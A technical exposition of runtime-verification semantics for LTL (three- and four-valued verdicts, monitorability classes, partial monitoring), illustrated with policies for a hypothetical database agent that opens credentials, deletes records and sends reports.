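*A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that needs less computation, as a preliminary to its own semantics. The method evaluates a formula recursively on the recorded prefix. The name of an event is true or false at each position in the prefix and "?" at any position beyond its end. "Or" takes the higher of two values and "and" takes the lower, as in the truth tables that fail for LTL3. For F report, the method checks each position in turn for a report and counts the position after the end as "?". The result is "true" if the prefix contains a report and "?" otherwise.

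This takes time polynomial in the size of the input. Computing the exact LTL3 verdict is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem. The automaton's look-ups are still fast because the slow computation takes place before the run.

The drawback, which Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge, is that the truth tables miss tautologies and contradictions. The method gives "?" on every prefix for the tautology (GF report) ∨ (FG ¬report), and it also gives "?" for the two conflicting reporting rules after the deletion. On (X approve) ∨ (X ¬approve), it answers "true" later than progression with a simple simplifier, because it has to read the second event first.

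Bartocci and colleagues prove that whenever the recursive method returns "true" or "false", LTL3 returns the same verdict. The same holds for progression with a weak simplifier, provided that each simplification rule replaces a formula with an equivalent one. Neither method can raise a false alarm about a policy, so an operator can rely on its final verdicts.

### Two reasons for "?"

An incomplete method can output "?" for two reasons. Future events may still decide the verdict, as when the agent has opened a credential and P3 depends on what it does next. Or past events may already have settled the verdict and the algorithm has failed to detect this, as with the conflicting reporting rules. The output is the same in both cases, but in the first the agent can still comply, while in the second it may be too late, and waiting for more events may never change the output.

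An engineer can tell the two apart by checking whether any trace satisfies the remaining formula and whether any trace violates it. If both checks find a trace, the verdict is "?" because it depends on future events. For P3 with an open credential, *close* followed by *other* forever satisfies the formula, and *other* forever violates it. If either check finds nothing, the verdict should already have been final. These checks are slow in the worst case, but an engineer could run them only before an action that is hard to undo, such as a deletion, instead of after every event.

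For a fixed policy as short as P1, the automaton is the better choice because it is small and produces "?" only when the verdict depends on future events. Progression makes more sense when operators add policies during a run or want to see what the agent still has to do. However, its "?" needs the additional check before anyone takes it to mean that the agent can still comply.

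## Which policies can ever receive a final verdict

A monitor can report some violations with certainty even though the agent's future actions are unknown. It flags every violation of a safety policy at the shortest bad prefix, for example, when the database agent breaks P1 by deleting records before anyone has approved.

By contrast, an agent that opens a credential and keeps it forever violates the "eventually" in P3, but the run contains no event at which a monitor could correctly output "false".

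### Why a monitor cannot refute "eventually"

After any prefix u, the agent can still satisfy P3 by closing any open credential and never opening another, or violate it by opening one and never closing it. The verdict is therefore always "?", however long u is.

A better algorithm would not help, because any monitor that output "false" after u would be wrong if the agent then closed the credential. A person reading the same log would have the same problem. But the proof assumes that the agent may produce any event next, so an engineer who can rule out some continuations may be able to refute P3.

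P2 can at least become true, but its monitor can never raise an alarm about missing reports. Bauer and colleagues note that policies with the form of P3 often arise in practice.

### Ugly prefixes and three kinds of monitorability

For P3 every prefix is ugly, even the empty one, because no further events can make it good or bad. A prefix can have the verdict "?" without being ugly. For example, P1's verdict after *other* is "?", but the next event may settle it.

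In the finite-state monitor, an ugly prefix leads to a state with output "?" from which no path reaches a "true" or "false" state. Bauer and colleagues call such a state a trap, because minimisation leaves it with transitions only to itself. A minimal monitor has at most three traps, one each for good, bad and ugly prefixes. Once the monitor enters a trap, its output can never change, so the operator can switch it off.

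Researchers have used ugly prefixes and their absence to define what it means for a policy to be monitorable. Three definitions matter here:

- A policy is weakly monitorable if it has at least one good or bad prefix.
- It is monitorable, in the standard sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, if it has no ugly prefix.
- It is strongly monitorable if every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix.

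Every strongly monitorable policy is monitorable, because an infinite trace that began with an ugly prefix would never receive a final verdict. Every monitorable policy is weakly monitorable, because its empty prefix is not ugly and so some finite run must lead to a verdict. Amjad and colleagues prove both inclusions and show that neither holds in reverse.

P1 satisfies the standard notion but not the strong one. Until the agent deletes something or receives an approval, either event would settle P1, so no prefix is ugly. But on an infinite run where neither event occurs, the verdict stays "?" throughout.

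The formula (GF a) ∨ (X b) separates the weak notion from the standard one. For the database agent this could be (GF report) ∨ (X approve), which is true if the agent sends infinitely many reports or its second event is an approval. If the second event is an approval, the policy is true from then on. Otherwise only GF report remains, which no finite run can prove or refute. The prefix *other, approve* is therefore good and the prefix *other, other* is ugly.

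| Policy | Ugly prefixes | Strongest notion that applies |
|---|---|---|
| X approve: the second event is an approval | none | strongly monitorable |
| P1, no deletion before an approval | none | monitorable |
| P2, a report at some point | none | monitorable |
| P4, every credential closed within three events | none | monitorable |
| P5, P1 and P3 together | all with an approval before any deletion | weakly monitorable |
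| (GF report) ∨ (X approve) | all whose second event is not an approval | weakly monitorable |
| P3, every credential closed eventually | all | none |

The strong notion is too demanding for most rules about a long-running agent. A policy is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety and a guarantee policy, because then every violating run has a bad prefix and every satisfying run has a good one. Since there are only six kinds of event, there is also a fixed number of events by which every run has its verdict. If there were no such number, prefixes without a verdict would exist at every length. Some first event would then begin such prefixes of every length, as would some second event after it, and so on. These events would form an infinite trace that never receives a verdict, which contradicts the definition. A strongly monitorable policy can therefore restrict only an opening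 stretch of the run, such as the first fifty events. *Adventures in Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar limit in a different logic. Formulas without recursion, which look only a bounded number of events ahead, have monitors that detect every satisfaction and every violation. For formulas with recursion, a monitor may be able to detect all satisfactions or all violations, but not both.

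The standard notion covers much more, including every safety policy, every guarantee policy and some policies that are neither. Bauer and colleagues cite the last group against the popular belief that monitoring suits only safety policies. With the database agent's events, their example becomes ((open ∨ other) U report) ∨ G other. Before its first *report*, the agent may only open credentials or produce *other* events, and if it opens one, it must eventually report. Until the policy is settled, a *report* would make it true and a *delete* would make it false, so no prefix is ugly. But the monitor outputs "?" for ever both on an endless run of *other*, which satisfies the policy, and on an endless run of *open*, which violates it. With a safety policy, knowing that the output would stay "?" for ever would be enough to conclude that the agent complied, but here it would not.

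Joining two monitorable policies with "and" gives another monitorable policy. Any prefix can be extended with events that settle the first policy. If they make it false, the conjunction is false too. If they make it true, it stays true, and further events can then settle the second policy and thus the conjunction. Joining two weakly monitorable policies, however, can give a policy that is not weakly monitorable. For example, (GF report) ∨ (X approve) and (GF report) ∨ (X ¬approve) are both weakly monitorable, but their conjunction is equivalent to GF report, which never receives a verdict. An engineer who checks each rule for weak monitorability and then joins them should therefore check the result again.

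### The same "?" before and after the approval

P5 requires both P1, which is monitorable, and P3, which is not even weakly monitorable. Before the first approval, the monitor for P5 is useful because a deletion makes P5 false immediately. Once an approval occurs with no earlier deletion, P1 holds whatever happens next and what remains of P5 is exactly P3, so every prefix from that point on is ugly.

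The finished monitor for P5 is the three-state monitor for P1 with one output changed:

| State | Output for P1 | Output for P5 | Final verdicts on P5 still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval and no deletion yet | ? | ? | false |
| B: the approval came first | true | ? | none |
| C: a deletion came first | false | false | false |

On the run *other, open, approve, delete*, the monitor for P5 outputs "?" after every event. After each of the first two events, the next deletion could still trigger an alarm. After the third, no later event can trigger one. The monitor's internal state changes from A to B at that point, but an operator who sees only the output cannot tell that alarms are no longer possible.

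### Whether to discard such policies

Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined monitorability relative to a prefix in 2006. A policy is monitorable after a prefix u if some finite extension of u settles whether the policy holds. The weak notion of monitorability requires this for at least one prefix, and the standard notion requires it for every prefix. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, explain that much of the field prefers the standard notion because it guarantees that a monitor never keeps using memory and computing time after a verdict has become impossible. Under this rule an engineer would reject P5, and with it the check for unapproved deletions.

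Ferrando and Cardoso think this rules out too many monitors. They propose building the monitor anyway and having it stop once it reaches a state from which no verdict is possible. They apply this to a rover that inspects a nuclear facility, where one policy concerns staying out of areas with high radiation. The rover's computer has little memory to spare, so they want a monitor that runs while a verdict is still possible and then frees its resources.

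Recognising the moment to give up is a search through the monitor's states. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, had already described a more detailed version of this search. From every state with output "?", their tool Monic checks whether some path leads to a "true" state and, separately, whether some path leads to a "false" state. There are four possible results:

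| Can "true" still come? | Can "false" still come? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | P1 before any approval or deletion |
| yes | no | P2 before the report |
| no | yes | P4 before any violation, or P5 in state A |
| no | no | P3 always, or P5 in state B |

Chen and colleagues replace "?" with a separate output for each of these results, making six outputs including "true" and "false". They also use the results to sort whole policies into four classes. Three are for monitorable policies, where the verdicts reachable from the start are only "true", only "false", or both. The fourth is for non-monitorable policies.

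The search takes polynomial time in the size of the monitor, so building the monitor still takes the most computation. An engineer who rewrites formulas instead has no complete set of states to search, and would need to build an automaton for the remaining formula to know whether a verdict is still possible.

Knowing which verdicts are possible also helps to find mistakes in a policy. If an engineer wrote G((¬delete) W approve) instead of P1, the extra G would require the rule to hold afresh at every event, including the deletion itself, so every deletion would violate the policy, even after an approval. Both formulas are monitorable in the standard sense, so checking monitorability would not reveal the mistake. Checking the possible verdicts would, because P1 can become true, while the version with the extra G can only become false. Chen and colleagues make the same point with a stray G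 in a rule about notifications.

Monic checked the 97 usable formulas from the collection of specification patterns that Bauer and colleagues had used, taking 0.07 seconds on a laptop. It classified 55 as monitorable, of which 40 can only become false, 6 can only become true and 9 can become either. The other 42 are not monitorable. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm for at least 49 of the 97. Monic's result differs from that of Bauer and colleagues on one formula, which they had wrongly classed as non-monitorable after inspecting the monitors by hand.

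These numbers give only limited support to partial monitoring. The non-monitorable formulas in the collection have the single-state monitors that Bauer and colleagues found, so discarding them loses nothing. None of the 97 seems to behave like P5, which stops being useful partway through a run. However, most of the patterns express a single requirement. Policies like P5 arise when someone combines several requirements, as a company with a page of rules for its agent might well do.

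One could instead split P5 by hand, monitor P1 and drop P3. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, give a general way to do this using the safety completion of a policy, which is the smallest safety policy that contains it. The completion consists of all traces that have no bad prefix for the original policy. Ciccone and colleagues prove that a prefix is bad for the completion exactly when it is bad for the original, so monitoring either one raises the same alarms at the same events. The safety completion of P5 is P1. The safety completion of P3 allows every trace, because P3 has no bad prefixes.

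The completion also keeps the alarms that monitoring each rule separately would miss. For the two conflicting reporting rules (report eventually, but never after a deletion), it forbids deleting before the first report, which neither rule forbids on its own.

The matching construction for satisfactions is the largest guarantee policy contained in the original, which has the same good prefixes as the original. Running its monitor alongside the safety completion's monitor shows when a final verdict is no longer possible. A violation of the original is ruled out once the safety completion's monitor outputs "true", and a satisfaction is ruled out once the guarantee policy's monitor outputs "false". For P5, no trace belongs to the guarantee policy, so its monitor outputs "false" from the start. The safety completion's monitor outputs "true" at the approval, and from then on neither verdict is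 possible.

Partial monitoring seems the better practice for agents, mainly because its output is clearer. An operator who sees "no verdict is possible any more" knows to check the credentials some other way. Partial monitoring also saves memory, but a three-state table takes almost no memory to begin with. The saving becomes significant when the system runs a separate copy of the monitor for each of thousands of credentials, which is the situation Chen and colleagues address. The output must also look different from "true". If the system switches the monitor off in both cases and shows a blank screen, the operator can't tell a policy that holds from one that nobody is checking.

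### If the agent may stop at any moment

The definitions so far assume that another event always follows. If a run may also end after any event, and a finished run counts as a complete trace, then every prefix has one more possible future, so fewer prefixes are good or bad.

Amjad and colleagues credit Aceto and colleagues with the result that only two policies remain strongly monitorable, the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies. This is because, if the agent may stop before its first event, the monitor must give a final verdict on the empty run before any event has occurred. Final verdicts never change, so the same verdict applies to all runs.

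The policy X approve, which requires the second event to be an approval, is an example of this loss. If the run must continue, the second event settles the policy. If the agent may stop after one event, and stopping there counts as a violation, the monitor cannot output "false" after the first event because an approval may still come. If the agent does stop, no second event arrives, so the monitor never reaches a final verdict.

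P4 can stop being a safety policy in the same way. Suppose that stopping with an open credential violates P4, and the agent opens a credential and then stops. This run violates P4 but has no bad prefix, because after *open* the agent could still have closed the credential at the next event. If P4 instead excuses runs that stop before the deadline, every remaining violation has a bad prefix and P4 is a safety policy again. An engineer who sets a deadline should therefore decide how the policy treats runs that end before it. P1 doesn't have this problem, because an early deletion violates it whether or not the agent continues.

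Some policies even lose weak monitorability when runs may end. For example, the policy that the run never ends is trivially true if every run is infinite, but if runs may end, no prefix can confirm or refute it. Amjad and colleagues conjecture that allowing runs to end generally makes the classes strictly smaller, but they leave the details open.

The difficulty comes from stops that the monitor cannot observe. If the software around the agent records a shutdown event, and no agent event can follow it, the run can only end. A monitor that takes this into account can output "false" at the shutdown if the agent has not sent the report that P2 requires, or still has a credential open, contrary to P3. For an agent that runs for weeks, that alarm may come very late.

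### Deadlines and conditions on the past

An engineer who needs earlier alarms can replace P3 with a policy that has bad prefixes, such as P4, which gets them by adding a deadline. Every trace that satisfies P4 also satisfies P3, so P4 allows nothing that P3 forbids.

A deadline can cause false alarms about agents that would have closed the credential later. Suppose an agent closes an open credential with probability 0.3 at each event, independently of what came before. It misses a three-event deadline with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. With a ten-event deadline the probability is about 3%, but over twenty credentials the chance of at least one false alarm is still about 44%. A twenty-event deadline reduces that 44% to under 2%, but the monitor then reports an abandoned credential seventeen events later than under P4.

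No fixed deadline reproduces P3 exactly. An agent that takes one event to close its first credential, two to close its second, and so on satisfies P3 but eventually breaks any fixed deadline. Few operators would mind an alarm about such an agent. A more practical weakness is that P4 counts events, not seconds. If the agent hangs after opening a credential, no further events arrive and the count never reaches three. To catch this, the monitor must also receive events from a clock.

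The other way to get bad prefixes is to put a condition on the past. Suppose a company requires an approval for every deletion but allows the approval to come afterwards. The policy is G(delete → F approve), which has the same form as P3 and never receives a final verdict. If the approval must come first, the company can write G(delete → O approve), where O φ ("once") means that φ holds at this position or held at some earlier one. The condition in brackets depends only on the events so far, so if it fails, no later event can repair it and the prefix is bad. Any policy that requires such a condition at every event is therefore a safety policy.

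This version allows exactly the same traces as P1. It no longer allows approval after the fact, so it would flag an agent that deletes a leaked password file in an emergency and gets permission a minute later. Like P1, it lets one approval cover every later deletion. To prevent this, the company could require each deletion to have a new approval, given since the previous deletion, which is again a condition on the past.

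Bauer and colleagues mention an earlier proposal to restrict the policy language to exclude certain obligations about the future. That would prevent policies that can never receive a final verdict, but it would also prevent anyone from writing a policy that an agent must eventually give up its credentials, even for checking a recorded shutdown.

Credentials can have a condition on the past too. For example, whenever the agent sends a report, it must already have closed every credential it opened. A monitor can output "false" as soon as the agent reports with a credential still open. But an agent that never reports can keep a credential forever without violating the condition. Attaching the condition to deletions instead would not work for this agent, because it may need the credential to delete. The condition should be attached to an event that the agent needs for its task but can carry out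 without the credential. If there is no such event, a deadline is safer.

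## The four-valued verdict: presumably true and presumably false

Deadlines and conditions on the past do not suit every requirement. A company may want its agent to give up every credential eventually but not care when. P3 states this requirement, but its LTL3 verdict is always "?". Bauer and colleagues found this unsatisfactory for such a common kind of rule. They wanted the output to show whether the agent has answered every request so far or left one unanswered.

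A four-valued monitor splits the inconclusive verdict "?" into two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false", either of which may change with the next event. To choose between them, the monitor evaluates the policy as if the run had ended with the last event it has read.

### LTL on a finished run

This requires a version of LTL for finite traces. Bauer and colleagues use FLTL, which has only the values true and false. Event names and the signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ keep their meaning, while the temporal operators refer only to events in the trace. F φ holds if φ holds at this position or a later one in the trace. G φ holds if φ holds at every position from this one to the last, and φ U ψ requires ψ to hold somewhere in the trace.

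The last event has no successor, so "next" is harder to define. FLTL has two versions of it:

- X φ ("strong next"): there is a next event, and φ holds there.
- N φ ("weak next"): if there is a next event, φ holds there.

At the last event of a finite trace, X φ is false and N φ is true, whatever φ is. The two agree at every other position, and they agree everywhere on an infinite trace.

FLTL needs both next operators, X and N, because negation turns one into the other. At the end of a trace, X approve and X ¬approve are both false because each requires a next event. ¬X approve is true there, so it can't be equivalent to X ¬approve. It is equivalent to N ¬approve, which is true when there is no next event.

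The two versions also explain how "eventually" and "always" behave at the end. F φ is equivalent to φ ∨ X F φ, so a duty the agent has not yet met counts as unmet. G φ is equivalent to φ ∧ N G φ, so a rule the agent has not yet broken counts as kept.

Bauer and colleagues credit FLTL to a 1995 textbook by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. Amjad and colleagues say that the book does not mention finite traces, and that logics for finite traces appear in earlier papers that Pnueli co-wrote, including one from 1985.

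### Combining FLTL with LTL3

On an unfinished run, FLTL alone would give premature verdicts, as every two-valued semantics does. Bauer and colleagues therefore use it only where LTL3 has no final verdict. In their four-valued semantics, RV-LTL, the verdict on a prefix is

- true, if the LTL3 verdict is "true";
- false, if the LTL3 verdict is "false";
- presumably true, if the LTL3 verdict is "?" and the policy is true in FLTL;
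- presumably false, if the LTL3 verdict is "?" and the policy is false in FLTL.

For P3, which requires the agent to close every credential eventually, the three semantics give these verdicts on the database agent's run:

| After the event | LTL3 | FLTL | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *other* | ? | true | presumably true |
| 2. *open* | ? | false | presumably false |
| 3. *approve* | ? | false | presumably false |
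| 4. *delete* | ? | false | presumably false |
| 5. *close* | ? | true | presumably true |
| 6. *report* | ? | true | presumably true |

The verdict is "presumably false" exactly while the agent holds a credential. On the same run, P1 is "presumably true" for two events and becomes true at the approval, while P2 is "presumably false" for five events and becomes true at the report.

Bauer and colleagues think that an existing commercial tool, the Temporal Rover, already worked much like this, though nobody had defined its semantics formally.

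### The case for a fourth value

The four maxims that Bauer and colleagues set out include impartiality (no premature final verdict) and anticipation (no late one). The other two carry over features of ordinary LTL:

- Existential next: X φ may be true only if there is a next event and φ holds there. The one exception is a φ that every trace satisfies.
- Complementation by negation: a policy and its negation must receive opposite values, and the two values must differ.

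| Maxim | FLTL | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential next | yes | yes | yes |
| Complementation by negation | yes | no | yes |
| Impartiality | no | yes | yes |
| Anticipation | no | yes | yes |

FLTL fails impartiality because it assigns true or false to every open policy. It fails anticipation on the formula `X true`, which means only that another event follows. After one event, FLTL evaluates this formula as false, although every infinite continuation satisfies it. LTL3 fails complementation because an open policy and its negation both receive "?".

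Together, the maxims require at least four values. If a policy is open, so is its negation, and impartiality rules out "true" and "false" for both. Complementation then requires the policy and its negation to have different values, so a single "?" is not enough.

Much of this argument depends on the requirement that the two values differ. The 2007 conference version, *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, required only that they be complementary. It counted "?" as its own complement, so LTL3 satisfied the maxim on negation and instead failed the one on "next", because it has only one next operator. Someone content with a single value for "not settled" has little reason to accept the stronger requirement.

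The maxims also do not determine which provisional verdict a prefix should get. A semantics that swapped "presumably true" and "presumably false" everywhere would satisfy all four maxims. RV-LTL takes its choice from FLTL, which treats the run as finished, so the case for that choice depends on whether this treatment is sensible.

### Building the monitor

The monitor runs two finite-state machines side by side. The first is the LTL3 monitor. To build the second, an engineer translates the policy into an automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the policy is true in FLTL, then makes the automaton deterministic with the subset construction. After each event, if the LTL3 machine outputs "true" or "false", the combined monitor gives that verdict. If the LTL3 machine outputs "?", the verdict is "presumably true" when the FLTL machine is in an accepting state and "presumably false"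 otherwise.

For P3, the LTL3 machine has one state. The FLTL machine has two, one where no credential is open and one where the agent holds one. An *open* leads from the first to the second and a *close* leads back. The combined monitor also has two states, and minimisation cannot merge them because their outputs differ. It therefore tracks whether a credential is open, which the LTL3 monitor does not. In the worst case, the combined monitor's size is still doubly exponential in the length of the policy.

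P5 combines P1 and P3, and its monitor grows from three states to five because it must track open credentials both before and after the approval. The monitor's output still does not show whether an alarm is possible. When no credential is open, the verdict is "presumably true" both before the approval, when a deletion would make P5 false, and after it, when no event can make P5 false. To learn which final verdicts are still possible, an operator also needs the search that Chen and colleagues describe.

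A monitor that rewrites the policy after each event can also find the provisional verdict. If the policy contains no next operator, the monitor replaces each outermost F or U part of the remaining formula with false and each outermost G or W part with true. After *open*, P3 becomes F close ∧ P3. The replacement turns this into false ∧ true, which is false, so P3 is presumably false. If the policy contains next operators, the monitor must also record whether it removed X or N, since X φ and N φ both leave φ.

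Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* describes a simpler four-valued logic, FLTL4, that evaluates a formula directly from its parts. At the last event, X φ is presumably false and N φ is presumably true, and a conjunction takes the lower of its two values. FLTL4 is impartial but does not anticipate. For example, after a deletion with no earlier report, the duty to report is presumably false and the ban on reports after a deletion is presumably true, so FLTL4 makes their conjunction only presumably false, while RV-LTL makes it false.

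FLTL is undefined before the first event, so Bauer and colleagues start the monitor at "presumably true" for every policy except those that are always true or always false. P2 and its negation therefore both start as presumably true, which violates the maxim on negation. An operator should ignore the provisional verdict until the first event arrives.

### The answer if the run ended now

According to Amjad and colleagues, a provisional verdict applies only if execution stops at that point. "P3 is presumably false" therefore means that P3 is not settled and that the run would violate it if it ended now. Bauer and colleagues explain provisional verdicts in terms of likelihood, writing that the policy is likely to remain unsatisfied after an unanswered request, but the definition does not include any measure of likelihood.

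*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a specification language with four similar verdicts. The middle two are "currently true" and "currently false", which are better names because "presumably" suggests a forecast.

Final verdicts assume that the run continues, so they do not show whether a formula would hold if the run ended now. For example, after one event, RV-LTL gives the formula X true the verdict "true" because another event must follow, but the formula would be false if the run stopped there.

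When an agent's session ends, the last provisional verdict is correct. Suppose the operator shuts the database agent down after the fourth event, *delete*. P3 is presumably false at that point, and the agent has left a credential open that it will never close. The software around the agent can treat the last provisional verdict as the result for the session and revoke the credential. If the session ends after the sixth event instead, P3 is presumably true and the agent has no credential left to close.

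The same applies to a log of a finished session. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replays recorded agent runs from existing security benchmarks through a monitor. No further events can arrive in such a replay, so it is appropriate to judge the trace as complete, provided the recording extends to the end of the session.

In some fields every run is supposed to end. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, study business processes, such as the handling of an order, in which each case eventually reaches a closing state. They use four similar verdicts under other names:

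- permanently satisfied: the run satisfies the policy now and will do so however it continues;
- temporarily satisfied: it satisfies the policy now but may violate it later;
- temporarily violated: it violates the policy now, but some continuation would satisfy it;
- permanently violated: it violates the policy now, and no continuation can repair this.

The continuations here are finite, and the run may also stop immediately. X true is therefore temporarily violated after one event, whereas RV-LTL gives "true". The logic used here also covers the empty trace, so P2 starts as temporarily violated.

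When continuations are finite, the monitor needs only one deterministic automaton for finite traces, rather than Büchi automata. An accepting state means "permanently satisfied" if every state reachable from it is accepting, and "temporarily satisfied" otherwise. Similarly, a non-accepting state means "permanently violated" if every state reachable from it is non-accepting, and "temporarily violated" otherwise.

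De Giacomo and colleagues also let one policy refer to the verdict on another. For example, a company could require the database agent to file a report once an unapproved deletion has permanently violated P1. They implemented their monitors in ProM, a widely used set of tools for analysing business processes.

The provisional verdict is still useful for an agent without a fixed end. An operator who is about to stop the agent can check P3 first and, if it is presumably false, let the agent close its credential. This does not show whether the verdict is a good guide to a run that will continue.

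*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the same four values another meaning. There, "presumably violated" means that a heuristic component, rather than a deterministic one, flagged the violation. The component may be wrong, and waiting for more events may not resolve that doubt. An RV-LTL monitor reads the events correctly, and its presumptive verdicts are uncertain only because later events could change them.

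### Equivalent policies with different verdicts

LTL3 guarantees that equivalent formulas get the same verdict. RV-LTL keeps this guarantee only for final verdicts. For example, X approve and N approve are equivalent on infinite traces, since there is always a next event. But after a single event, RV-LTL evaluates X approve as presumably false and N approve as presumably true.

The same can happen without any weak next in the policy. Suppose the agent must not send two reports in a row. An engineer could write G(report → X ¬report) or G ¬(report ∧ X report), which are equivalent on infinite traces. At the end of the database agent's run, whose last event is its only report, the first formula is presumably false because it requires a next event, and the second is presumably true. The second verdict is clearly right, since a run that stopped there would contain no consecutive reports. A program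 that simplifies formulas by the rules of ordinary LTL could turn one formula into the other and so change the monitor's output without any change in the policy.

P4, which gives the agent three events to close a credential, shows that both versions of "next" can be reasonable:

| After the event | P4 with strong next | P4 with weak next |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *other* | presumably true | presumably true |
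| 2. *open* | presumably false | presumably true |
| 3. *approve* | presumably false | presumably true |
| 4. *delete* | presumably false | presumably true |
| 5. *close* | presumably true | presumably true |
| 6. *report* | presumably true | presumably true |

A run that ends before the deadline with a credential open counts as a violation under strong next but not under weak next. An engineer who wants to catch credentials abandoned at the end of a session should choose strong next.

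These examples show that a rule proposed by Amjad and colleagues (2026) does not hold for every policy. They claim that an open safety policy can only be presumably true and an open guarantee policy only presumably false. LTL3 would then be enough for both classes, because the reader could translate each "?" into the one provisional verdict available. The claim holds for P1 and P2. But P4 is a safety policy, and with strong next it is presumably false for three events. X approve belongs to both classes, so the claim would require it to be both presumably true and presumably false after one event.

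The claim does hold for safety policies written using only event names, their negations, ∧, ∨, N, G and W. Such a formula is false on a finished trace only if the events so far have already violated it. No continuation can undo the violation, so the prefix is bad and the verdict is "false". While the policy is open, the verdict must therefore be "presumably true". Swapping true and false in this argument shows that a policy written with X, F and U in place of N, G and W can only be "presumably false" while it is open.

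An engineer can also remove the dependence on wording by adding an endless sequence of empty events to the prefix and evaluating the policy in ordinary LTL. Because the trace is then infinite, equivalent formulas always get the same verdict. On the database agent's run, P4 is then presumably false while the credential is open, and both versions of the rule against repeated reports are presumably true at the end. The engineer must check how the empty events affect each policy, because a rule such as "every event is a report or an approval" would fail at the first one.

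## When a provisional verdict misleads, and the proposed repairs

A provisional verdict under RV-LTL is reliable when the run is about to stop. But monitors also display it while the agent is still working, and an operator will naturally take "presumably true" as a sign that things are going well. That reading is wrong at every second event for some policies and throughout the run for others.

### A verdict that never settles

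Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off forever. The light satisfies the policy GF on, which requires it to be on infinitely often. But RV-LTL outputs "presumably false" whenever the observation ends while the light is off.

The same thing can happen with an agent that has to keep its operator informed. Suppose the policy for the database agent is GF report, and the agent alternates between reports and other work:

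| After the event | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *report* | ? | presumably true |
| 2. *other* | ? | presumably false |
| 3. *report* | ? | presumably true |
| 4. *other* | ? | presumably false |

The verdict keeps flipping for as long as the agent runs, although the agent is doing exactly what the policy requires.

This happens because FLTL treats the run as finished. On a finished run, GF report requires F report to hold at every position. At the last position, F report holds only if the last event is a report, and in that case it holds at all earlier positions too. The verdict therefore depends only on the last event. FG report requires every event from some point on to be a report. That point may be the last event, so this verdict also depends only on the last event. FLTL therefore gives GF report and FG report the same value on every finite trace, even though an agent that alternates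 for ever between reports and other events satisfies GF report and violates FG report.

The verdict on P3 (the agent eventually closes every credential it opens) also flips if the agent alternately opens and closes a credential. Those flips are useful because they show whether a credential is open, whereas the flips for GF report only repeat what the last line of the log shows.

For GF report, no monitor that computes its verdict from the prefix can guarantee that the verdict eventually stays right. Suppose one did settle on "presumably true" in every run that satisfies the policy, and on "presumably false" in every run that violates it. If it receives only *other* events, it must at some point output "presumably false", because a run that continued that way for ever would violate the policy. If it then receives only reports, it must at some point output "presumably true". Repeating both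 steps for ever produces a run with infinitely many reports, which satisfies the policy, but the verdict never settles.

Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider, in *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL* (2012), therefore interpret the provisional verdict differently for different kinds of policy. They use a classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, in which GF report and P3 are recurrence policies: something has to happen again and again. A persistence policy, such as FG ¬delete, requires something to hold without interruption from some point on. For recurrence policies, they prove that a run satisfies the policy exactly when the good verdict appears infinitely often. (A final "true" also counts as good.)

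On this reading, the flipping verdict in the table needs no correction. An operator should check whether "presumably true" keeps coming back, and should give little weight to the "presumably false" verdicts in between. If the agent stops reporting after the third event, "presumably true" never returns.

Amjad and colleagues mention another approach, QuickLTL, which Liam O'Connor and Oskar Wickström developed for testing software. QuickLTL requires a minimum number of observed states before it gives a provisional verdict. Counting that minimum from the start of the run would only postpone the flipping, since later events change the verdict just as early ones do. Counting from the start of each wait would work better. If the monitor had to observe at least two events before it called a missing report "presumably false", the alternating agent would never get that verdict, because its next report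 always arrives in time.

Such a minimum works like the three-event deadline in P4, except that the agent can reverse the verdict by reporting late. The engineer still has to choose the number and faces the same trade-off between false alarms and late alarms.

### A verdict that is wrong at every event

Morgenstern and colleagues also describe a more serious failure. Their policy is FG p1 ∨ FG p2, meaning that from some point on, either p1 always holds or p2 always does. On the infinite trace that alternates between p1 and p2, RV-LTL outputs "presumably true" after every event, although the trace violates the policy.

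For an agent, the policy might concern a migration. A company is moving its records from an old database to a new one. It lets the agent choose which to use, but the agent has to settle on one of them eventually, because records split between the two are hard to reconcile. Each event is a call to one database, *old* or *new*, and the policy is FG old ∨ FG new. The agent alternates for ever and never settles:

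| After the event | FG old, if the run ended now | FG new, if the run ended now | RV-LTL | With the repaired "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. *old* | true | false | presumably true | presumably true |
| 2. *new* | false | true | presumably true | presumably false |
| 3. *old* | true | false | presumably true | presumably true |
| 4. *new* | false | true | presumably true | presumably false |

The RV-LTL monitor would output "presumably true" after every event of every possible run, because the last call always goes to one database or the other. The verdict therefore gives an operator no information about this policy.

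The trouble comes from the "or", which is true at one event because of the old database and at the next because of the new one. FLTL does not check whether the same half has stayed true. Morgenstern and colleagues repair this by adding the check. Their breakpoint is the last event with the verdict "presumably false", or the start of the run if there has been no such event. The "or" gets the verdict "presumably true" only if the same half has been true at every event since the breakpoint.

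In the table, FG old is true at the first event, so the verdict is "presumably true". By the second event, neither half has been true at every event so far, so the verdict is "presumably false" and the second event becomes the breakpoint. At the third event, the check covers only that event, and FG old is true there. At the fourth, the check covers the third and fourth events, and neither half was true at both.

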